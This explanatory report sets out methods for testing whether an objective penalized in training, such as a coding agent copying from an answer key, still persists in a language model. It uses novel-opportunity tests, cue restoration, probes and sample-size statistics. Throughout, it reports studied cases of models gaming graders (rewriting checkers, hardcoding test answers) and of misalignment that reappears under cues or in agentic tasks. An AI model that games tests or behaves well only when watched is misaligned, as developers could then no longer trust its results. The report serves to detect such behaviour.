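# Testing whether a penalized goal persists in an AI model, with new opportunities and internal evidence

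## What it means for a penalized goal to persist

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, making responses that score well more likely and responses that score badly less likely. Sometimes the model learns an unwanted way of scoring well, and the developers penalize that behavior. If the penalty works, the behavior becomes rare, but the aim behind it may persist. Researchers test for this by putting the model in situations that offer new ways to act on the aim, and by examining the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

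Suppose a developer trains a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, on programming exercises with an automatic grader. Early in training, the agent finds a file called answers.txt, copies from it and gets full marks. From then on, it opens that file in most runs. The developer notices and starts subtracting points from any run in which the agent opens it. After a few thousand more runs, the agent no longer opens the file.

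The training may have erased the aim of finding the answer key, so that the agent would now solve exercises honestly in any setting. Or the aim may be intact and only this route closed, so that the agent would still retrieve the answers from a folder whose version history holds an old copy. Or the aim may have no effect in ordinary use but return under a *cue*, a feature of the input that triggers a behavior the model otherwise does not show. The cue could be as slight as the formatting of the original exercises.

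### Removal and suppression

The *penalized objective* is the unwanted aim that later training punishes or trains away, which here is finding the answer key. *Removal* means that this objective no longer guides the model's choices in any context. *Suppression* means that the model no longer acts on it in the contexts the training covered but would still act on it in some others. A blocked route and an aim that a cue activates are both suppression, but they differ in what brings the behavior out again.

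In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced this dependence on a cue with fairly ordinary training. They started from models finetuned (trained further on a narrow dataset) to write insecure code, which makes the models give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They then finetuned these models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could pass the standard questions and still give malicious answers when the prompt contained a code-related cue, such as an instruction to format the reply as a Python string. In a variant that mixed both kinds of data from the start, with insecure code making up 20%, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions and to 22.3% of the same questions with the Python template.

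These experiments diluted or overwrote the bad behavior with good examples rather than penalizing it. They show that training can hide a behavior that a cue still brings out, but not how often a penalty has this effect. The interventions also made misaligned answers less common when the cue was present, which suggests that training can weaken a tendency while hiding what remains of it.

A clean behavioral record fits removal and suppression equally well because tests sample only some contexts, and both explanations predict good behavior in contexts that resemble the penalty training. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that an agent may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the skill (the coding agent may not manage to search a version history), and that a system with a misaligned goal could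 behave well in a test when doing so serves that goal. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) treats the disappearance of a behavior right after training and its absence after further, unrelated training as separate measurements, since a suppressed behavior may come back, which is called *reactivation*.

### Activations, directions and representations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its *activation*, which the next layer revises. In GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model that Arghal and colleagues studied, the list has 2,880 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 2,880 dimensions.

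A *direction* is an arrow in that space, and moving along one arrow often corresponds to changing one concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an observation about the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so a single arrow represents the change of gender in both pairs. A later and better-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the activation along it, the model wrote about the bridge.

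Finding a direction can take little more than averaging. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, took the mean of each set and subtracted one from the other. Write *z* for an activation, *v* for such a direction scaled to length one, and ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ for how far *z* reaches along *v*. Three tools follow from this:

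- A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. In its simplest form it checks whether ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ exceeds a threshold.
- *Steering* adds the direction, replacing *z* with *z* + α*v* for some chosen strength α.
- *Ablation* deletes the direction, replacing *z* with *z* − ⟨*z*, *v*⟩*v*.

A *representation* of a concept is any pattern in the activations that varies with that concept. It need not be a single direction. Lee and colleagues give counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. They also describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% at one layer. The model represented the stones by owner rather than by color. A researcher who probes the coding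 agent for "opens answers.txt" could similarly miss a representation of "gets hold of the grader's solution".

### Recognition, reliance and pursuit

If a probe for answer keys still works on the penalized coding agent, people would say the representation is still there. That could mean that the model recognizes answer keys, that its output depends on them, or that it pursues them.

*Recognition*, the weakest reading, means that activations differ between inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not. A probe that separates the two on fresh examples is enough to establish it. Recognition can easily survive even a complete change in behavior. Zhao and colleagues examined three open chat models and found that the activation at the last token of a user's instruction mostly reflects whether the instruction is harmful, while the activation at the very end of the prompt mostly reflects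 whether the model will refuse. Finetuning the models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the representation of harm. That finetuning encouraged unwanted behavior, whereas a penalty discourages it, but a penalized model can also still recognize answer keys after it has stopped opening them. Similarly, a model could still detect a trigger after training has removed the triggered behavior. Most users would want a coding agent to recognize answer keys.

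*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *reliance* on a concept from *expression* of it. A model relies on a concept if its output would change when the concept changed, while expression is how much of the concept is present in the model's outputs or activations. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but should not base the score on it. In the simplest case, the score is *s*(*z*) = ⟨*w*, *z*⟩ + *b*, where *z* is the model's activation vector, *w* is a fixed vector of weights and *b* is a constant. Moving *z* along the gender direction *v* then leaves the score unchanged exactly when ⟨*w*, *v*⟩ = 0. Even in that case, ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ can still vary by any amount between applicants, so a probe can read gender from the activations.

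Fel and colleagues showed the same separation in a trained image classifier. Their training photographs put every waterbird over water and every landbird over land, so the classifier could learn to label them from either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, it scored 51.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. Penalizing reliance on the background raised that score to between 93% and 97.7%. A probe fitted to detect the background before the penalized training still worked almost perfectly afterwards under some of these penalties, but its accuracy fell toward chance under the ones that produced the highest scores. The classifier could therefore stop using the background with or without losing the information about it.

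Testing whether a model relies on information encoded in its activations requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that high probe accuracy does not mean that a model uses the information, and argues for deleting a property from the activations and observing how the predictions change. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a successful intervention: when researchers altered the board position encoded in the Othello model's activations, its moves changed to match. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues could decode the approximate location of the goal square in a grid that their agent was navigating, but swapping in activations from a grid with a different layout affected the agent's moves only when they swapped them at all layers at once.

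What a model uses now also differs from what it could learn to use. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that explaining an existing model requires knowing only what it uses now. For a penalized objective, what the model could learn to use matters too, because the objective could be reactivated.

A model can rely on a representation of something without aiming at it. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to rely on recognizing harm to refuse a harmful request, even though its response expresses no harm. Similarly, the coding agent might leave answers.txt closed precisely because its activations mark the file as an answer key. Ablating the direction would then change its behavior for the worse. The developer's penalty applies to what the agent does with the file and leaves open what its decisions rely on.

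*Pursuit*, the strong reading, means that the model selects actions because they lead to the outcome. This is the reading that matters for persistence. The evidence for pursuit is flexibility. The agent takes whichever route yields the answers, including routes that no training run rewarded, and drops a route that no longer yields them.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) provides the clearest demonstration. Researchers first used invented documents to teach the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models (AI systems that score responses during training) have 52 particular biases, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it also exploited biases held out of this training. The behaviors were linked only by what the model had learned about each one earning a high score, so the natural explanation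 is that it aimed to score highly. Switching internal features concerned with reward-model bias on and off also changed whether the model put chocolate in the recipe. Both results are needed, because the held-out biases connect the behavior to an aim, while the switching experiment connects it to an internal representation.

### The word "goal"

All three explanations of the coding agent's good conduct depend on it having had a goal to begin with. It may only have had a habit of opening any file named answers.txt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this problem with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical,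 learned behaviour seems more likely. A similar test for the agent would be to move the answers to a file with another name, or to leave answers.txt in place but make it clear that the file is empty.

"Goal" is therefore an operational term. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that we can predict its behavior, in altered situations as well as familiar ones, by assuming it does. They think this assumption is shakier for language models than for animals, because we can take an animal's hunger or fear for granted and infer its beliefs from its actions, while a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. Arghal and colleagues likewise say that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

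Some researchers prefer to avoid the language of goals. Dubiński and colleagues describe their models as having learned conditional behaviors, or "conditional personas", and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution with mentalistic terms when experiments have not established what those terms imply. One can restate "the goal persists", with little loss, as a prediction that the model will find new ways to reach the same outcome in some set of situations. Researchers can test that prediction without settling whether the model wants anything.

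### Reference models and model organisms

Both kinds of test need a baseline. Any capable model has some representation of answer keys, and even a model without the objective will sometimes open a file it should have left alone. Researchers therefore compare the penalized model with a *reference model*, a similar model that never acquired the objective. For the coding agent, a good reference model would have gone through the same exercises with no answer file in the folder.

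Researchers also need test cases where they already know what is wrong with the model. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can try out methods on it; Anthropic's bias-exploiting model is one. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares each organism with the model it started from, on prompts that contain the trigger for the flaw and on matched prompts that lack it. The matched prompts show whether the organism is responding to the trigger or misbehaves everywhere.

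They also found that many organisms have flaws besides the intended one. In one published set, ordinary finetuning had reduced the score for general chat quality to 85.7% of the original model's and the score for natural-looking written reasoning to 46.7%. An internal difference between such an organism and its reference may reflect this damage rather than the objective.

### Four possible outcomes

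In this report, behavior is *clean* if the penalized model acts on the objective no more often than the reference model does, across tests that include new opportunities and plausible cues. The internals are *active* if at least one measurement aimed at the objective distinguishes the penalized model from the reference, and *quiet* if none does.

| | Internals quiet | Internals active |
|---|---|---|
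| Behavior clean | The result one would expect after removal | No test brings the behavior out, but an internal measurement still separates the model from the reference |
| Behavior not clean | The model acts on the objective in some test, but no internal measurement separates it from the reference | The result one would expect if the objective persists |

Every entry depends on what the researchers tried. "Clean" covers only the opportunities they offered, and "quiet" covers only the detectors they fitted. Fel and colleagues warn that a concept may still be present when a particular detector fails to find it. "Active" needs a further label for the type of evidence, because a probe that detects only recognition and an ablation that changes the agent's choices would both put a model in the right-hand column.

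## Building behavioral tests around opportunities the training never covered

After penalizing an agent for opening answers.txt, a developer who checks whether it still opens that file learns only whether the penalty worked on the punished act. To find out whether the objective persists, the developer needs a *novel-opportunity test*, which gives the agent a way or an occasion to get the answers, one absent from the penalty training.

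### From the punished act to a set of opportunities

To build a test, developers first describe the goal without mentioning the punished act. If the model was punished for opening answers.txt, its goal might have been to get the grader's solution without solving the exercise or, more broadly, to get full marks with the least effort. Early training rewarded both goals equally, but they predict different behavior later. A model with the broader goal may rewrite the grader to accept anything, and a test that offers only hidden solutions would miss this. Developers can rarely tell in advance which description is right, so they should write tests for several.

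The next step is to list the ways a model could pursue each candidate aim and the contexts in which it could do so. The coding agent could recover an old copy of the answers from the version history, read the expected output in the grader's log, or search a colleague's folder. It could do any of this in a programming exercise, a data-analysis job or a customer's live project.

Even a small environment can offer more than one way to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle from the game Countdown, where the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the code that checks the solution, so they could cheat by changing the target to a number they could reach or by rewriting the checker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first been trained on another model's worked examples, rewrote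 the checker in practically every run where it cheated. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no such training, always changed the target. A penalty for only one of these methods would have missed the other model's cheating.

The developer then withholds some routes and contexts from the penalty training. Ideally, the earlier runs in which the agent learned to cheat also exclude them. If those runs had also rewarded copying from the version history, and the penalty didn't cover it, a later hit (a run in which the agent acts on the objective) might show only that an old habit survived.

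The way a developer detects cheating determines which opportunities remain unpenalized and available for testing. In Countdown-Code, all cheating involves editing a file, so a simple comparison of the files before and after catches both methods. A penalty based on this comparison covers every known method in the environment, so the developer has to look for held-out opportunities in other tasks. Deliberately leaving a method unpenalized is unattractive in a model that people will use, but a developer can do it in a separate copy trained for the experiment. A held-out opportunity can no longer serve as one once someone trains on it.

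Each test prompt then needs matched controls, which differ from it in one respect. Suppose the test's version history contains the answers. One control has an ordinary history without solutions, which shows how often the agent reads the history for legitimate reasons. Another has a history with solutions to a different exercise. An agent that is looking for the answers should copy them in the test, but stop reading the history in the controls once it sees that the answers aren't there.

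The match has to be close because small differences in framing can greatly change how models behave. In two scenarios from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an agent checks experimental data against statistical thresholds and writes a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data. The same models misbehaved in 4.5% of runs when it was for a grant renewal. A developer who tested only the grant scenario would have underestimated how readily the models misbehave. One who compared a penalized model on the first scenario with a reference model on the second could not have separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the framing.

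Finally, the experimenters run every prompt, including the controls, on the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, provides an example of a closely matched reference. The team tested whether rewarding good conduct in one domain improves it in others, using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that makes high-scoring responses more likely. In their strictest comparison, two models received identical data for 95% of the training compute. For the remaining 5%, one model got more of the standard data and the other got health conversations with rewards for traits such as truthfulness. Any systematic difference between the models should come from that 5%. A penalty experiment can use the same design, varying only the training that instilled the objective.

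### New routes, new tasks and restored cues

Opportunities can be new in several ways, and they support different conclusions.

| What the test changes | Example for the coding agent | What a hit supports | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route, in a familiar task | The answers are in the version history | The agent reaches the same outcome by means that no training run rewarded | The agent may not have found the route |
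| The task | A data-analysis job has its expected output in a nearby folder | The tendency extends beyond programming exercises | The objective may be active only in exercises |
| A restored training cue | An unrelated job has the formatting of the original exercises | The behavior still depends on a feature of its training context | A different cue may bring it out |

Giving a model a new way to pursue a suspected aim provides the best evidence that it has that aim, as Anthropic's held-out reward-model biases did. Giving it a new task is more useful for learning how far the problem extends. Restoring a cue can show that training suppressed a behavior without removing it, but the behavior could be a reflex to the cue rather than the pursuit of an aim.

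Khalifa and colleagues changed both the task and the way to cheat. After training their models on Countdown puzzles, they gave them ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. They typically cheated by writing the visible tests' expected answers straight into the program, which is quite different from rewriting a checker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 38% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any of this training.

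The researchers also tried penalizing cheating. Solving the puzzle earned a reward of 1, failing earned 0, and cheating earned 1 − *p*, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties reduced cheating on the new problems too, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. The penalty therefore reduced a kind of cheating it had never punished, which counts against the idea that it only discouraged the kind it did punish.

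The remaining 15% on HumanEval is still five times the original model's rate. Some of the tendency evidently persisted, but this is a poor example of hidden persistence because the model still cheated where the penalty applied. Cheating on the puzzles fell below 20%, and even under the largest penalty, a successful cheat received a reward of 0.25 while an honest failure received nothing. The original model is also an imperfect reference because it had no puzzle training. A better reference from the same experiments is a model trained with identical reinforcement learning after the researchers removed the cheating examples from its initial finetuning data. Its cheating on the puzzles stayed near zero throughout.

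Researchers can test whether training carries over between two kinds of task in both directions. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their health-only training improved results on 17 evaluations outside health. A second model, whose 5% contained no health or science conversations, improved across ten evaluations of health and mental health. The second result makes it less likely that the first occurred only because health conversations are an unusually good source of general lessons. A penalty study could likewise punish cheating in programming and test for it in data analysis, then do the reverse with another copy of the model.

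### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues, whose work with insecure code appears in the previous section, focused on prompts that restore cues from training. They call the result *conditional misalignment*, meaning that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when the prompt resembles the data that taught it to misbehave.

In one experiment, the researchers used 6,000 recipes. Half were for fish and seafood and contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. The other half were safe recipes for other dishes. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two in which poisonous fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30%. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to cooking, each in a generic version and a sea-themed one, and sampled 100 answers to each.

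After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner party. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They first discarded incoherent answers and any recipes, so these rates don't include more poisonous recipes. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, when the questions had no connection to the sea.

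The main text reports zero misalignment on generic prompts for every mixture, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several generic questions when only 10% of the mixture was poisonous recipes, and gave more at higher shares. For GPT-4.1, the cue raised the rate of a behavior that ordinary testing could already detect.

The insecure-code mixtures produced a larger gap. With 20% insecure code and the Python template in the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%, compared with 25.0% and 43.3% with the template. A web-application template or a note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate.

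For some questions, the rate rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased, and additional training runs confirmed that this pattern was not noise. A test that uses only one question could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

Training on bad data first and good data afterwards is closer to what a developer does after discovering a problem. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of benign chat, it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The GPT-4o models trained on the 90% mixture had reached 25.0% with the same prompt, so the later training seems to have removed most of the conditional misalignment as well as nearly all of the unconditional kind. How serious the remaining 0.41% is depends on how often the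 cue occurs in use and what the model can do when it does.

The obvious way for a developer to choose cues is to copy the system prompts, file names and formatting from the runs that rewarded the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester without access to those runs would guess the right cues.

Some of their own cues would have been hard to predict even with the data at hand. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This is *inoculation prompting*, in which an instruction during training accounts for the bad behavior, so the behavior should disappear when the instruction is removed. Without the instruction, most of the models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler. They did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, never to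 adopt unexpected characters. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", models from some training runs never identified themselves as Hitler, while models from others did so 90% of the time.

### After reinforcement learning from human feedback

Dubiński and colleagues finetuned models on examples. Developers often correct models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead, which is closer to a penalty because it makes responses that people would rate highly more likely and other responses less likely.

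In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied RLHF on chat-like prompts to Anthropic models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training brought misalignment to zero in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic evaluations, where the model carries out tasks with tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this "context-dependent misalignment".

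The 70% is the highest figure among several evaluations, and it is a share of the misalignment before RLHF, not a share of runs. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs before RLHF, 70% of that would be 7% of runs. This is still the more worrying result for someone relying on a penalty, because no one had to reconstruct an odd cue to elicit the behavior. It appeared in a whole class of ordinary uses that the corrective training had left out, and in tasks where a model can do more damage than in conversation.

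*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread of misalignment from cheating in reinforcement learning, using a simple open environment. It also found that inoculation prompting reduced this spread.

These misaligned models misbehaved in many ways, and nobody established that a single objective caused it. The result is relevant to persistence because the corrective training covered chat, while the misbehavior appeared in agentic work. A developer who has penalized the coding agent only in single-turn exercises should therefore include long tasks with tools among the held-out contexts.

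### How many runs a clean result needs

Suppose a model acts on the objective with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it never does so in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, this is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

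Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 95% upper bound on the hit rate is about 3% after 100 runs with no hits, and 0.1% after 3,000. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work in emergency medicine that recommends this rule and exact binomial intervals, because the usual bell-curve approximation can fail when an event is rare or absent from the data.

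The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

At a rate of 0.41%, the result is 730. That rate and the others below, except the 0.1% in the last row, come from the experiments with recipes and insecure code.

| Hit rate per run | Where it came from | Runs for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 22.3% | GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, Python template | 12 |
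| 8.7% | GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes, fishing trip | 33 |
| 1.4% | GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes, seafood dinner | 213 |
| 0.41% | GPT-4o, insecure code then 10,000 benign examples, coding prompt | 730 |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 2,995 |

With only 100 runs, a tester would miss the 0.41% behavior about two times in three. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) emphasizes that observing no instances of a behavior never proves that its rate is zero. It calculates that a behavior with a true rate of 0.5% still has a 0.67% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs.

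All of this assumes that the test prompts could bring the behavior out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to work out what happens when they cannot. Let *q*₁ be the chance of a hit if the objective persists, and *q*₀ the chance of a hit if it does not. After *n* clean runs, the odds that it persists change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

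If *q*₁ = 0.0041 and *q*₀ = 0 for the coding prompt, Λ is about 0.05 after 730 clean runs. A developer who began with even odds should then think persistence, at that rate, about 20 times less likely than removal. But if every prompt lacks the cue and the model never acts on the objective without it, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal. The fraction is then 1, as is any power of it, so no number of clean runs would change the odds.

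The rule of three still holds in that case, but it bounds the rate only on prompts like those in the test. A developer can therefore report a tiny upper bound without learning anything about the conditional behavior.

Choosing better prompts usually helps more than adding runs. For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, a 95% chance of a hit takes 12 runs with the Python template but at least about 750 with plain questions, where the rate is below 0.4%. Kaur gives a hypothetical example with a wider gap. In it, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while on a benchmark the unsafe model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. One failed attempt by the procedure provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts without misbehavior. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models would provide no evidence.

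Runs also have to be reasonably independent. Sampling one prompt 730 times gives a good estimate of the model's behavior on that prompt, but not on others. One of the GPT-4o models that had received the 10,000 benign examples was noticeably misaligned on only two of the eight questions with the coding prompt. A tester who had picked the other six would probably have seen no misalignment, regardless of sample size. Testing many prompts with a few samples each is usually a better use of the budget. The runs would be even less independent if the model recognized the test and behaved well throughout.

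Showing that a kind of penalty removes an objective requires testing several models trained with it. Thousands of runs on one model can establish only how that model behaves. In the Hitler experiment, repeating the same training with different random seeds produced results ranging from 0% to 90%.

When the reference model also produces hits, the developer has to compare two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

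*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs for each model. Telling 15% from 3%, the HumanEval rates after the strongest penalty and before any training, takes about 85 runs each. Telling 4% from 3% takes about 5,300. This is a good reason to design opportunities that the reference model has little cause to take, such as a solution that no one would open while doing honest work.

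### Incapacity and newly learned behavior

An agent that doesn't exploit a new route may simply lack the skill, so its restraint alone doesn't show that the penalized goal is gone. To check, the developer can add an explicit instruction to recover the old answer file to a copy of the same task, then count how often the agent succeeds. If it succeeds 90% of the time when told to and never does so unprompted, lack of skill is a poor explanation for its restraint. If it fails when told to, the developer should drop the route or make it easier. A penalized model may also refuse the instruction, so the developer has to separate refusals from failed attempts. Running the same test on the reference model helps, because that model never went through the penalty and has less reason to refuse.

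The way researchers calculate a cheating rate can also make a model that is unable to cheat look like one that chooses not to. Khalifa and colleagues calculated cheating only among solutions that passed the visible tests. Had they divided by all solutions, a model too weak to pass any test would have scored zero. Their choice makes the rate easier to interpret, but a penalty that changes how often the model passes will also change which solutions are counted. Reporting the rate among all solutions as well avoids this problem.

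A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may be buggy rather than cheating. In one LeetCode example, a model wrote a general algorithm that mishandled overlapping time intervals, but no overlap in the visible tests exposed the error. In a HumanEval example, a model checked whether the input was one of the two lists in the visible tests and returned the stored answer for each. The researchers counted only the second kind of failure as cheating. They used another language model to distinguish the two kinds, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial (Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.60 and 0.81). Because these labels are imperfect, a difference of one or two percentage points between a penalized model and its reference is weak evidence.

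An agent that shows the behavior in a test may have learned it after the penalty or picked it up from the test prompt, rather than retained the penalized goal. For example, a prompt that mentions how easy it would be to read the answers might lead any model to read them. Running the reference model on the same prompt reveals this, provided the two models had the same kind of training apart from the objective.

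Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on requests for insecure code that gave a legitimate educational purpose. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question had a similar classroom framing. As a control, models finetuned on secure code stayed near zero with and without the framing, so neither the classroom prompt nor finetuning on code in general can explain the 7.1%. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the finding may not carry over to other models.

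When a model is trained in two stages, separating an old tendency from a new one takes more than one reference model. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, studied a case where the second stage brings out a behavior that did not appear after the first. They trained models on documents about fictional characters, one of whom, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then trained the models to explain science in Ducky's style. Neither the documents alone nor the style training alone produced the unwanted behavior in any responses. Together they produced it in 23% to 93% of responses, across three characters and two models. Training on a similar style instead, such as that of an ordinary teacher, produced it at most 10% of the time. The unwanted behavior therefore depended on both the documents and the particular training that followed.

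For a penalized agent, the corresponding design compares four models: one that learned to seek the answers and then received the penalty, one that only learned to seek them, one that only received the penalty, and one that had neither. The developer can prompt the penalty-only model to cheat during training so that there is cheating to penalize. If that model searches the version history as often as the model that had both kinds of training, the penalty runs may have taught it that answers are worth finding. If only the two models that learned to seek the answers search the history, the behavior more likely comes from the original objective, and comparing those two shows how much the penalty reduced it.

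## Probing for the penalized objective before and after training

A behavioral test reveals an objective only in runs where the model acts on it. A probe reads the model's activations, so it can detect a difference even in runs where the model does nothing wrong. The developer of the coding agent would fit a probe before the penalty training, while the agent still opens answers.txt, and then use it to look for the same pattern afterward.

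### Building a probe

The developer starts with two groups of runs that differ in the property of interest. How they label the runs determines what the probe can detect. If the positive examples mention an answer key and the negative ones don't, the probe will at best learn to recognize answer keys. To study the agent's choices, the developer needs runs in which a key is always available, labeled by whether the agent tries to use it. Fel and colleagues used labels of this kind for an agent that could read a forbidden file. They took activations at the token that begins a tool call and labeled each call as prohibited or permitted.

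The developer then chooses which layer and token to probe. For the coding agent, a natural choice is a middle layer at the last token before the agent issues a command. The developer can try several layers, as long as they select the layer using one set of runs and report results on another.

The simplest probe uses a *difference of means*, *v* = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. A reasonable threshold for the score ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ is the value halfway between the scores of the two averages. The main alternative is a *logistic probe*, which estimates the probability that an example is positive as

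*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(⟨*w*, *z*⟩ + *b*)).

Fitting it means choosing *w* and *b* so that the correct labels are as probable as possible.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, (*x*, *y*). Two runs in which the agent is about to cheat give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two honest runs give (1, 0) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so *v* = (3, 1) and the score is 3*x* + *y*. The cheating runs have an average score of 17 and the honest runs 7, so the threshold is 12.

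A logistic probe fitted to the same four runs, with no limit on the size of its weights, settles on a different direction, (1, −1). Within each group the two numbers rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other cancels this variation. Both cheating runs then score 3 and both honest runs 1, so the threshold is 2. Seven new runs show how the two probes compare:

| New run | Activation | Difference of means (threshold 12) | Logistic direction (threshold 2) |
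|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | (7, 4) | 25 | 3 |
| Cheating | (5, 2) | 17 | 3 |
| Cheating | (3, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| Honest | (4, 3) | 15 | 1 |
| Honest | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| Honest | (2, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The logistic probe is the better detector here, but its direction, (1, −1), poorly describes what changes when the agent is about to cheat. On average both numbers go up, while the logistic direction has the second going down. This matters when a researcher wants to alter the activations as well as read them. Fel and colleagues penalized a bird classifier's reliance on the image background along each kind of direction. With the image encoder frozen, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the logistic direction.

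### Scoring a probe

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The runs in the table form 12 pairs, each with one cheating run and one honest run. The difference of means ranks 11 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a probe's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. The difference-of-means probe correctly classifies two of the three cheating runs and three of the four honest ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.67 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.71. The logistic probe gets 1 on both measures, and an uninformative probe would get about 0.5 on both. Ordinary accuracy is less useful because cheating may be rare. If the agent cheats in 1% of runs, a probe that labels every run honest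 is 99% accurate.

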